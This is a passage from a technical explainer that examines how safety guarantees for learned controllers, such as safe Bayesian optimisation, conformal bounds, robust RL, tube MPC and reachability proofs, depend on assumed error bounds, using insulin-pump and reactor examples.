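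Its full name is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the collection of functions that a given kernel can build. The kernel $k$ supplies a bump centred on any chosen point. Adding bumps of different heights $\alpha_i$ gives a function $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, whose norm follows from

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

A gently varying function needs only low bumps and has a small norm. A function that changes sharply between inputs that are similar under the kernel needs tall bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so its norm is large. Suppose $f$ falls from +1 at one input to −1 at another. Its norm is at least 1.4 if the kernel similarity between the two inputs is 0, at least 4.5 if it is 0.9, and at least 14 if it is 0.99. The norm therefore depends on the kernel as well as on the plant.

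Fiedler and colleagues examine the error bound used in safe Bayesian optimisation. This method tunes a controller on the real system, testing one setting per experiment, and must never try a setting that breaks a safety limit. For an insulin controller, $f(x)$ might be the day's lowest glucose with setting $x$, and the limit $h$ might be 70 mg/dL. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe. It tries a new setting $x$ only if the error bound and a cap on how steeply $f$ can change together imply that $f(x)$ is above $h$.

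### Why engineers can't supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues review the many formulas for the RKHS norm and find that none leads from ordinary engineering knowledge to a number. Some need exact values of the unknown function and in practice yield only lower bounds, but safety requires an upper bound. Others express the norm as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation, which gives a good intuition for what a large norm means but isn't enough to determine whether a particular reactor has a norm of 3 or 30. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the point for control engineers and calls the assumption of a known bound a severe limitation.

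Engineers can't find the right bound by trial and error either. SafeOpt is meant for systems where a single violation is unacceptable, so they have no tuning phase in which to learn that a bound is too low.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong value by generating 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and running SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. In some runs they replaced the formula for $\beta$ with the fixed value 2, since published implementations commonly use 2, 3 or 4. In others they used the formula with different assumed norms and a permitted failure probability of 1%. The table also includes LoSBO, their own alternative. Performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold toward the best possible value, as a share of the distance between them.

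| Bound used | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Norm of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Norm of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.9% |

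With a norm of 2.5, the average violation rate over all 100 functions stays just within the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and a company with one reactor has only one function. For the worst function, violations occurred in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, or about 13%.

Choosing a deliberately high norm isn't a good solution. Even with the correct norm, the bounds were so wide that 30% of runs never started, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot judge what a cautious value would be, since they have no sense of the norm's scale. The kernel can also be wrong even when the norm is right. When the kernel assumed that the function varied over distances four times longer than the true ones, roughly one run in ten broke the limit.

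### Slopes in place of norms

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning the steepest slope the true function can have, and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it accepts a new setting $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,|x'-x|\ge h.$$

If $E$ and $L$ are both correct, the true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$ and can't fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance from $x$. Every setting the algorithm tries is therefore certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor kernel makes the search less efficient but not less safe.

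Suppose the lowest glucose measured at the present setting was 95 mg/dL, the noise is at most 8, and we estimate that each unit of change in the setting changes the lowest glucose by at most 50. With a limit of 70, the estimate implies that settings up to $(95-8-70)/50=0.34$ units away are safe. If the true change per unit is 80, a move of 0.34 could bring glucose down to 60.

An engineer can at least discuss a slope, because it measures how sensitive the outcome is to a setting. In both applications, though, the constants are harder to estimate than they look. For a pump user, $E$ has to cover more than sensor error, since the same setting gives a different lowest glucose after a long walk or a late dinner. For an exothermic reactor, peak temperature may respond mildly to feed rate over most of the range but very steeply near runaway, so a slope estimated from normal operation would be too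 small in the region that matters most for safety.

Fiedler and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by calculating the slope from the true function and adding 10%, which nobody can do with a real plant. They also reject estimating $L$ from experiments in this setting, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that slopes and noise limits are usually unknown too, and they keep the RKHS norm but estimate it during the search. The norm of a fitted Gaussian process rises towards the true function's norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would be too optimistic. PACSBO instead trains a neural network, on artificial functions with known norms, to predict the true norm from the fitted norm and the density of the data.

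A second step corrects the network's prediction. The algorithm generates $q$ random functions that pass close to the measurements, computes their norms and accepts an estimate $B$ only if

$$B\ge\text{average norm}+\text{range of norms}\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}}.$$

The added term is about 1 with 1,000 random functions, norms that span a range of 20, and $\delta=0.01$. More random functions make it smaller.

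The theorem behind this correction assumes that the true function's norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. If the true function is rougher than average, generating more random functions won't help, because the algorithm generates them all in the same way. Engineers now have to guess the range from which the algorithm draws the bumps' heights, instead of guessing the norm.

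*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the successor to PACSBO, gives statistical guarantees for its norm estimate and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Its tests include RL rules in physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Estimating the norm is clearly better than guessing it, but it still requires an assumption about how the function behaves between measurements, because a function can fit any finite set of measurements and still have a narrow spike between them.

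### Reading a bound off past errors

Conformal prediction needs neither a norm nor a slope. Suppose a model has made 99 glucose forecasts, and an engineer sorts the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the bound is the error at position

$$(99+1)\times 0.95=95.$$

If the 95th smallest error is 23 mg/dL, the next error has a 95% chance of being at most 23, so a controller meant to keep glucose above 70 must keep its forecasts above 93.

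The argument uses only ranks. If the next error and the 99 old ones come from the same source and their order carries no information, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked by size. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, so there is no penalty like the factor of 55 in the lutein study.

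Even when the assumption holds, the method has two limits. First, the 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineer might have collected, and about one set in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new cases. Second, covering rarer errors requires a longer record. With 99 errors, the highest coverage available is 99%, which uses the largest recorded error as the bound. Coverage of 99.9% requires 999 errors.

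### What a new controller does to the coverage

The rank argument fails if the new error comes from a different source than the old ones. Installing a new controller changes the source because it changes the doses. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning from historical records, where the learned policy can reach combinations of state and action that are rare in the data.

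The loss of coverage has a simple limit. Let $P$ be the distribution of the old errors and $Q$ that of the new ones. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. One such event is that an error stays within the conformal bound. Its probability can therefore fall by at most that distance:

$$\text{coverage under }Q\;\ge\;0.95-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

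Suppose the new controller behaves like the old one nine times out of ten and otherwise gives doses that aren't in the records. The distance is at most 0.1, so coverage is at least 85%. Coverage falls nearly that low, to $0.9\times0.95$, or 85.5%, if every forecast for an unfamiliar dose misses by more than 23 mg/dL.

As a realistic example, Lee and colleagues measured a rise in forecast error from 11.57 to 20.69 mg/dL when their network chose the doses. If both sets of errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, a bound of 23 mg/dL would cover 95% of the first set but only 73% of the second. The distance between the two distributions would be 0.27, so the inequality would guarantee at least 68% coverage of the second set.

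Nobody can calculate the distance before the new controller has run, because it depends on errors that haven't happened yet. Collecting those errors means running the controller without a valid bound. Widening the margin afterwards changes the doses again, which changes the errors too. Engineers can avoid this circularity by changing the controller in small steps, or by updating the bound continuously during operation.

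### Training on every model within a radius

Robust constrained RL tries to make the controller safe before it meets the plant, by requiring it to respect its limit on a whole set of models. Let $p_0(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$ be the simulator's distribution for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The set $U$ contains every model $p$ whose distribution lies within a radius $r$ of the simulator's for each state and action. Training then looks for the control rule $\pi$ that solves

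$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in U}J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in U}C_p(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_p$ is the expected reward under model $p$, $C_p$ is an expected cost, such as hours below 70 mg/dL, and $d$ is the highest acceptable cost. If the real plant belongs to $U$, a rule that satisfies the constraint is safe on it by definition.

Small errors per step can add up to a large error over a batch. Suppose the simulator gives a 0.1% chance of overheating at each of 50 steps, or 4.9% per batch, just within a limit of 5%. With a radius of 0.002 in total variation, the worst model has a 0.3% chance per step, or 14% per batch, so robust training would reject the rule and look for a more cautious one. If the true distance is 0.005, a rule with an estimated worst case of 0.3% per step could have a 0.6% chance, or 26% per batch.

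In 2024 Sun and colleagues published an algorithm for this problem that handles large and continuous state spaces. Later work has tried to make the approach easier to use. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from domain randomisation, which trains a rule on many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Plain randomisation is practical but can still produce unsafe behaviour, so SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators give different predictions of what happens next.

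The guarantee in *SPiDR* assumes a bounded Wasserstein distance between the real system and every simulator, according to its conference slides. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model predicts a glucose of exactly 85 mg/dL and the patient always ends up at 75, the distance is 10 mg/dL. A bound in those units is easier to discuss than an RKHS norm. However, the penalty in *SPiDR* depends only on how much the simulators' predictions differ. If every simulator lacks the dawn phenomenon, as every virtual patient in UVA/Padova did before 2017, their predictions of morning glucose are all wrong in the same way and the penalty stays small.

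Another approach narrows the set with real data. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a short list of numbers $z$ describes the environment, and the controller estimates it from $N$ real observations. Expected cost is then at most

$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error in $z$ and $L_c$ limits how much the cost can change per unit of error. If $z$ were insulin sensitivity and an error of 10% added at most one percentage point to time below 70, a limit of 4% would become 6% for an error of 20%. The proof assumes that training has already made the rule safe for every value of $z$, including the true one. That covers parametric mismatch. It doesn't cover a plant that no value of $z$ describes.

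Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that earlier work made transferring an agent to a new environment safe only if that environment preserved the dynamics relevant to safety. Their method addresses changes in those dynamics. A larger radius also allows for more change, but in the standard formulation the worst case can differ at every step, so the controller prepares for a patient whose insulin sensitivity always takes the worst possible value. With a large enough radius, no rule satisfies the constraint.

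### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Measuring the radius makes it less arbitrary. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random disturbances. Their result is a function $\gamma(x,u)$ of the state $x$ and the action $u$, so the allowance for error can be larger where the model is less accurate.

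The procedure covers the range of states with small balls of radius $\epsilon$. For every action at the centre of each ball, it runs the simulator for one step many times, averages the results and subtracts the model's prediction. An optimiser then finds the lowest function that lies above all the measured differences. The final $\gamma$ is this function plus two allowances, one for points between the centres, equal to $\epsilon$ times a sum of Lipschitz constants, and one for averaging a finite number of runs. A controller designed for the model, with $\gamma$ as a disturbance, should then work in the simulator.

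Sangeerth and colleagues tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Their earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic, and its controller caused collisions in 44 of 1,000 runs. With the new gap function, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours.

The robot's stated guarantee of 95.95% depends heavily on an assumed bound $M$ on the simulator's variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an average of $N$ runs is off by more than $\delta$ is at most $M/(\delta^2N)$. For the robot's position, the paper gives $M=0.007$, $\delta=0.01$ and $N=1{,}000$. These values make the limit 0.07, but the paper reports 0.0028. If the printed $M$ is right, the overall guarantee would be about 57%. One of the figures may be a misprint, and in either case a larger variance bound weakens the guarantee. The proof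 also applies the inequality to one combination of state and action at a time, but the bound must hold at every combination along a trajectory. The guarantee applies only to the average trajectory and not to individual runs.

The larger gap for safety on a real system is between the simulator and reality, and the method assumes this gap is small. An engineer could use the method to measure the gap between the Bergman model and the UVA/Padova simulator to any precision, but the measurement would miss any effect absent from both. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real data in future work. Their current design ran the simulator 1,000 times from each of many chosen starting states, but no patient or reactor can repeat a state exactly.

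### Testing a new controller on the old one's records

Dejavu, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), evaluates a new controller without measuring the simulator's error. It assumes that a safe controller already runs on the real system and that its operation is recorded. A simulator produces a candidate to replace that controller. Before the candidate runs on the real system, Dejavu uses the records to estimate the cost the candidate would have incurred.

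The estimate works by reweighting. If the old controller chose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$ and the candidate would choose it with probability $\tilde\pi(a|s)$, that step gets the weight

$$\rho=\frac{\tilde\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

and a sequence of steps gets the product of its weights. Stretches of the record that resemble the candidate's behaviour count for more. On average, the weighted costs equal the candidate's true cost on the real system, whatever simulator it came from. A poor simulator only produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass it.

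Suppose the old controller gives a slightly larger dose 10% of the time and the candidate would give it 50% of the time. Each larger dose then has a weight of 5, and three in a row have a combined weight of 125. Weights this large make the estimate unstable, so Dejavu caps them at a chosen value $\rho_{\max}$ and assumes that the true weights never exceed it. If they do, the estimated cost is too low, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

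The records can reveal this failure. Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1. In the example, a cap of 20 lowers the average over three steps to 0.895, because the rare sequence of three larger doses no longer gets its full weight. Tangri and Calliess call this average the retained mass, and they prove that the resulting error in the cost is at most a constant times the shortfall from 1.

Dejavu uses a betting argument to decide when there is enough data. A gambler starts with one coin and bets, record by record, that the candidate's average cost is below some value $m$. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ coins is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, a gambler who reaches 20 coins has good evidence that the average cost is below $m$. This holds however often anyone checks the total, so the test can stop as soon as the bound on the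 cost falls below the limit. Later candidates draw on a shared risk budget, which keeps the chance of ever installing an unsafe controller below a fixed total.

The method works only if the old controller varies its actions at random, because a standard PID controller always responds to the same inputs with the same action and leaves no records of alternatives. The candidate must also stay close to the old controller, because a weight of 1.02 per step multiplies to 300 over a day of 288 five-minute steps. Nobody may use the current controller's records to train or choose the candidate. "Safe" refers to the average cost, so a candidate can pass even if a few of its batches go badly wrong.

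*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the new rule learn on the real system. The algorithm explores with a learned model and returns to a conservative controller when that model can't rule out a violation. The proof that the system stays safe throughout learning again depends on regularity assumptions about the real dynamics.

### Which of these numbers can a patient or plant check?

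All of these methods replace the unknown model error with another number, but the replacements differ in how far real data can test them.

| Method | Number from outside | What real data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process bound | RKHS norm | That an assumed norm is too low |
| LoSBO | Steepest slope and largest noise | That an assumed slope or noise limit is too low |
| Conformal prediction | Distance between old and new errors | Actual coverage, once the new controller runs |
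| Robust constrained RL | Radius around the simulator | The distance in conditions the plant has visited |
| Simulation-gap function | Distance from simulator to reality | The distance in conditions the plant has visited |
| Dejavu | Cap on the weights | Whether the cap distorts the estimate, before the candidate runs |

Measurements can show that an assumed upper limit on a norm or slope is too low, but they can't confirm that it is high enough. If two measurements $y_1$ and $y_2$ are taken a distance $D$ apart, each with an error of at most $E$, the slope somewhere between them must be at least $(|y_1-y_2|-2E)/D$. A steeper stretch could still lie between measurements, however many are taken, so the upper limit has to come from another source. For a reactor, that source may be a heat balance, if the engineers know how every reaction can accelerate, which the staff in Louisville did not.

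Coverage is the easiest to check, since it only takes counting how often the bound fails. If a 95% bound were correct, it would fail in 20 or more of 200 forecasts well under 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for that many failures. The forecasts have to be far enough apart to be roughly independent. At one every three hours, collecting 200 takes 25 days, and the patient is already using the new controller during that time.

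Engineers can only partly check a radius or a gap function against operating records. The records can show how far off the simulator was at 390 K, but a plant that has never run at 420 K has no records at that temperature, and the safety limit often lies in the range without records.

Dejavu's cap is the only number in the table that engineers can check before the new controller acts. But the test assumes that all the records are independent samples from a system that does not change. If the catalyst has aged or the patient's insulin sensitivity has shifted since the old controller produced the records, the test can approve a controller that is unsafe for the current plant or patient.

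## Can limits be proved for a whole range of patients or plants?

Random tests can miss a rare combination of conditions that causes harm. If a controller fails only when three patient parameters all lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, a test on 300 random virtual patients has a 74% chance of missing the failure. In a worst-case proof, the engineer instead fixes an interval for every uncertain parameter and disturbance, then shows mathematically that no combination inside those intervals can take the system across a limit.

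There are two common ways to prove that a limit holds for a whole range of patients or plants. One is to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the controlled system could enter, and check that it stays clear of the limit. The other is to look only at the limit itself and show that the system always moves inwards there.

### Turning glucose back at the limits

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) look only at glucose limits. Their controller is a fixed formula, not a learned one, but its proof shows what anyone must assume to guarantee such limits. The theorem doesn't specify the shape of one function in the formula, and they plan to have a neural network learn it.

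They write the Bergman model with glucose $G$ and blood insulin $I$ measured from their resting levels $G_b$ and $I_b$:

$$\dot G=-S_G\,G-X(G+G_b)+D$$
$$\dot X=-P_2X+P_3I$$
$$\dot I=-n(I+I_b)+u/V$$

The parameter $S_G$, called glucose effectiveness, is the rate at which the body returns glucose to its resting level without extra insulin. As before, $X$ is the insulin action that lowers glucose after a delay, $D$ is glucose from food and $u$ is the pump's output, which spreads through a volume $V$. The proof assumes known lower and upper bounds for $S_G$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and $n$. It also assumes that food adds glucose at a rate of at most $\overline D$ and that the pump can deliver any output between zero and $\overline u$.

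The controller works backwards through the three equations. It first decides how much insulin action it wants, then how much blood insulin that requires, then how fast to pump:

$$X_{ref}=\kappa_1\Psi(e_G),\qquad I_{ref}=\kappa_2\Psi(e_X),\qquad u=\overline u\,\Psi(e_I)$$

Here $e_G$ is the position of glucose between the limits, from −1 at 70 mg/dL through 0 at 125 to 1 at 180. The function $\Psi$ is 0 for negative inputs and rises to 1 when its input reaches 1. The controller's target for insulin action above the resting level is therefore zero when glucose is below 125 and the maximum, $\kappa_1$, when it is at 180. The other two inputs, $e_X$ and $e_I$, are the gaps between the target and estimated levels of insulin action and blood insulin, each divided by the largest gap the design allows at that time.

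The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. To arrive from below, it can't be falling at that moment. But the target for insulin action is then $\kappa_1$, and an earlier step of the proof shows that the true insulin action misses its target by at most $p_X+\Delta_X$, where $p_X$ is the widest gap the design allows and $\Delta_X$ is the largest error in the estimate. Glucose must therefore be falling if

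$$(\kappa_1-p_X-\Delta_X)\times 180>\overline D.$$

If the inequality holds, glucose can't reach 180 mg/dL. The inequality doesn't depend on any particular patient's parameters, so the limit applies to every patient whose parameters lie within the intervals.

### How much leftover insulin the floor allows

At 70 mg/dL the controller wants no extra insulin action, but an amount up to $p_X+\Delta_X$ may remain from earlier doses. The pump can't take it back. Only the body's own return towards its resting level can raise glucose, so the proof needs

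$$S_G\,(G_b-70)>(p_X+\Delta_X)\times 70.$$

Singh and colleagues use an average glucose effectiveness of 0.028 per minute and a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL. At the floor of 70 mg/dL, the body then raises glucose by $0.028\times10=0.28$ mg/dL per minute, so the leftover insulin action must stay below $0.28/70=0.004$ per minute. If the patient's glucose effectiveness is 30% lower, this limit falls to 0.0028. The limit is even more sensitive to resting glucose. With average glucose effectiveness, it falls to 0.0008 at a resting glucose of 72 mg/dL. If resting glucose is 70 or below, no positive limit satisfies the condition.

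Insulin action halves about every 28 minutes in this model. If a meal dose has raised it to 0.016, it takes 55 minutes to fall to 0.004, even if all the extra insulin leaves the blood immediately. The target for insulin action must therefore move slowly enough for the true level to follow it down. A further condition in the theorem ensures this by limiting the target's speed, with the average parameters, to less than $0.025\times0.004=0.0001$ per minute, each minute.

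The permitted speed for the insulin-action target is very slow compared with a meal. If food can add up to 5 mg/dL per minute, insulin action must be at least $5/180=0.028$ when glucose is at the 180 mg/dL ceiling. At the permitted speed, the target would need more than four and a half hours to reach that level from zero. A meal that keeps adding 5 mg/dL per minute takes glucose from 125 to 180 in about half an hour, even if insulin action runs the full 0.004 above its target. So the theorem's conditions can't all hold for meals of that size. Singh and colleagues write that they verified the conditions, but they give no values for $p_X$, $\Delta_X$, $\kappa_1$ or $\overline D$, so we can't tell how large a meal the theorem covers.

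### Perfect scores until the equations change

They compared the controller with four others over three simulated days with ten unannounced meals. The first patient had the average parameters. The second was three times as sensitive to insulin, but the other controllers still assumed average sensitivity.

| Controller | Time in range, average patient | Time in range, threefold sensitivity | Lowest glucose, threefold sensitivity |
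|---|---|---|---|
| Glycemic Safety Tube | 100% | 100% | 80.0 mg/dL |
| Linear MPC | 100% | 100% | 80.0 mg/dL |
| PID with a safety layer | 96.9% | 98.5% | 80.0 mg/dL |
| Nonlinear MPC | 96.5% | 96.7% | 80.0 mg/dL |
| Sliding mode control | 96.3% | 64.1% | 66.6 mg/dL |

Linear MPC did equally well without a proof, although it needed several hundred times as much computation per step. With the Safety Tube, glucose never fell below its resting level of 80, so these runs did not test the proof at the lower glucose limit.

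Singh and colleagues then ran 300 randomised three-day simulations. In each, they varied $S_G$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ by up to 30% and the resting levels by up to 10%, changed meal times and sizes, or did both. Time in range was 100% in every run. The virtual patients all obey the three equations above, so the only mismatch was parametric.

They next tested the controller, without retuning, on six virtual patients in Simglucose, the implementation of the UVA/Padova simulator that Zhang and colleagues also used. Its model uses different equations, with 13 state variables instead of three. With meals of 40, 60 and 40 g, average time in range was 93.4%. Glucose never fell below 70, but it spent an average of 6.6% of the time, about 95 minutes a day, above 180, the ceiling that the theorem guarantees for the smaller model. All six patients exceeded that ceiling, the worst for 10.4% of the time.

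Those would be good results for a controller that receives no meal announcements, and no patient went above 250 mg/dL. The fasting runs are a better test of the guarantee, though. Three of the six patients crossed 180 without eating. According to the theorem, this can't happen in the three-equation model, because at 180 both the body's own regulation and the insulin action lower glucose and no food raises it. An unexpectedly large meal can't explain these crossings, so one of the proof's assumptions about the body or the estimates must have failed.

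The Bergman equations put insulin straight into the blood and leave out its slow absorption from under the skin. The proof at the glucose ceiling requires insulin action to be high already when glucose gets there. With slower absorption, the pump can be running at full speed while most of the insulin has yet to reach the blood. Wider intervals for $S_G$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and $n$ wouldn't help, because the absorption step is missing from the equations themselves.

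Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state model and that extending it to 13 states is an open problem. They list insulin absorption and sensor delay among the effects to include next. No low glucose occurred in the larger simulator, which is encouraging, but this is a test result on six virtual patients. The controller's caution may explain much of it, since the controller commands no extra insulin action when glucose is below 125, and average glucose in these runs was around 140.

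### Three standard deviations as a hard bound

The sensor measures only glucose, so the controller estimates insulin action and blood insulin with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model's predictions with measurements. The filter also computes a standard deviation for each estimate. Singh and colleagues set the allowance $\Delta_X$ to three of these standard deviations, and their proof assumes that the estimation error never exceeds it, although it could.

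Even if the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviation is exactly right, 0.27% of errors exceed three standard deviations. With a reading every five minutes, that happens about five times a week for each estimated quantity. A single such error may not cause harm, because the proof also assumes the worst case for everything else, but the proof no longer guarantees safety for all time.

The standard deviation is also unlikely to be right, because the filter calculates it from the Bergman equations with population-average parameters. For the patient with threefold sensitivity, the filter predicts only a third of the insulin action that each unit of blood insulin produces. If the true insulin action is 0.012 and the filter predicts 0.004, the error is 0.008, twice the whole allowance at the floor. Glucose readings will correct part of this error, but the calculation doesn't ensure that the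 three-sigma bound is wide enough to cover the rest. Singh and colleagues call the method model-free because the control formula contains no patient parameters, but the filter and the proof both depend on the model.

The proof has another gap. It assumes that the estimates change continuously, but the filter updates them in jumps, which can take an estimate outside its permitted range.

### The largest meal that stays safe

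A computer can also do the proof by calculating reachable sets, which makes more detailed models possible. Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues used a tool called ProbReach to do this for PID insulin controllers in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017). They used a patient model by Hovorka and colleagues that has eight state variables.

An ordinary simulator calculates one glucose curve for one meal, with small numerical errors. ProbReach takes an interval of meal sizes and calculates guaranteed bounds around every curve those meals can produce. If the bounds stay inside the safe band, that proves safety for all those meals. If they don't, the meals may still be safe, because the bounds are wider than the true set of curves, so ProbReach splits the interval and checks each piece. Some intervals stay undecided. No algorithm can settle such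 questions exactly for all nonlinear systems, so ProbReach works to a chosen numerical tolerance.

Shmarov and colleagues defined the safe glucose range as 4 to 16 mmol/L, or 72 to 288 mg/dL. The upper limit is well above the usual 180 mg/dL because they accept temporary high glucose after meals. They searched for the largest first meal for which glucose stays in range for 12 hours after that meal or any smaller one. This was 69.4 g of carbohydrate with a constant background dose and no feedback, and about 88 g with any of four PID controllers. The true limits may be slightly higher, because they counted only meals proved safe.

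A limit in grams is easier to use than a probability because a doctor or patient can compare it with a real lunch. For a day with three random meals averaging 40, 90 and 60 g, ProbReach calculated a 20% to 25% chance that glucose would leave the band at some point under the safest controller. This is because the average lunch was already larger than the provable limit of 88 g. In 1,000 simulated days, glucose was outside the band for at most 0.45% of the time on average, always above it.

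The first study assumed continuous, perfect glucose measurements. Two years later, *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) added a noisy sensor that reports every five minutes. The method searches for controller settings with a fast, approximate simulator, then uses ProbReach to check the best candidate rigorously on a random sample of meals and sensor errors. This gives a confidence interval for the probability of a safe day. In this study, a safe day also required glucose to stay within 0.25 mmol/L of its target for the last half hour.

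The target was a probability of at least 95%. For the best PID controller, the 99% confidence interval ran from 94.2% to 99.2%. The method didn't certify the controller because the interval's lower end is below the target, though the controller may well meet it. More samples would narrow the interval and could show whether it does, but the search had already taken 35 hours on a 32-core computer.

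Both studies use a single fixed patient and vary only the meals, their timing and, in the second study, the sensor noise, so a limit of 88 g applies to one set of body parameters. The method can in principle treat insulin sensitivity as uncertain too, but the computing time for the exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. ProbReach covers a range of meals for one patient, using a more realistic model than the three simple equations with which the Safety Tube covers a range of patients.

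### Tubes around a planned path

Chemical engineers more often build the worst case into an MPC. In tube MPC, the optimiser plans a path as if the model had no error, and a simple feedback rule pulls the plant back towards the plan whenever it strays. If the error per step has a known bound, the plant stays within a calculable distance of the plan. The region within that distance is the tube, and the optimiser has to keep all of it inside the limits.

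Take a reactor that must stay below 420 K. Let $e_k$ be the difference between its actual and planned temperature at step $k$, and suppose the feedback removes a fifth of this difference at each step while model error adds $w_k$:

$$e_{k+1}=0.8\,e_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le W.$$

Starting from zero, the difference cannot exceed $W(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots)=W/(1-0.8)=5W$. With $W=0.5$ K, the tube extends 2.5 K to each side, so the optimiser may plan for at most 417.5 K. If the true error can reach 1 K per step, the difference can grow to 5 K and the reactor can reach 422.5 K. The worst case requires errors of the same sign at every step, which random disturbances are unlikely to produce but a wrong heat-of-reaction coefficient tends to cause.

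The tube reduces the control capacity available to the plan, as well as the temperature range. The plan has to leave enough cooling unused for the feedback to correct a difference of 2.5 K.

*A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) applies tube MPC to a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which the feed concentration differs from its expected value by up to 0.5 mol/L. The controller kept temperature and concentration within the target region throughout.

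Constructing a tube is routine for linear models. For learned nonlinear models it is much harder, as *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) points out. The simplest method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the model can magnify a difference in one step. After $k$ steps the bound is

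$$W\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

With $L=1.2$ and $W=0.5$ K, the error bound is 93 K after 20 steps, and no useful plan fits inside the limits. The true error may be far smaller, since a model that strongly magnifies differences in one region can shrink them in another.

### A tube around a learned fermentation model

Krausch, Doff-Sotta and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning adaptive Model Predictive Control of Fed-Batch Cultivations*, get tighter tubes by building the neural network from convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like that of $x^2$. A convex function never falls below its tangent, and over any region the gap between the two is largest at the edge. For example, between 1 and 3, the gap between $x^2$ and its tangent at 2 is largest at both ends, where it equals 1. A single convex function can't represent a fermenter, but the difference between two of them can approximate any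 smooth function, so Krausch and colleagues train two convex networks together and subtract one from the other.

The controller linearises the model around its current plan and treats the linearisation error as a disturbance. Because of convexity, it only has to check this error at the tube's corners. The tube's cross-section is a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. With four state variables, it has five corners instead of the 16 a box would have.

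The method was tested on a simulated fed-batch fermenter that makes penicillin. The controller sets the feed rate every hour for 100 hours and must keep biomass below 3.7 g/L and substrate below 1 g/L. Two parameters are uncertain: the biomass produced per gram of substrate (0.333 to 0.5 g) and the feed concentration (180 to 220 g/L). The tube covers every combination of values in these ranges.

The controller also narrows these intervals as it runs. After each measurement, it discards any parameter value that fits the measurement only if the disturbance exceeded the assumed bound. In the simulation, the intervals shrank quickly for about ten hours and then slowly, because an efficient feeding plan varies too little to reveal much about the parameters. Adding small random changes to the feed sped up the learning but reduced the final product concentration from 0.96 to 0.93 g/L. Each decision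 took 12 seconds on average, which is fast enough when decisions are an hour apart.

A disturbance bound that is too small makes the tube too narrow, and can narrow it further by making the controller discard the true parameter values. Suppose a parameter's true value is 0.28 and its effect on substrate over one hour is 0.01 times that value, or 0.0028 g/L. If other model error adds 0.003 g/L, the measured effect is 0.0058 g/L. With an assumed bound of 0.001 g/L, the controller calculates that the parameter lies between 0.48 and 0.68 and discards the true value. The interval never widens again, so all later tubes are computed without the true value. The controller can sometimes detect the error, because later measurements may rule out all the remaining values.

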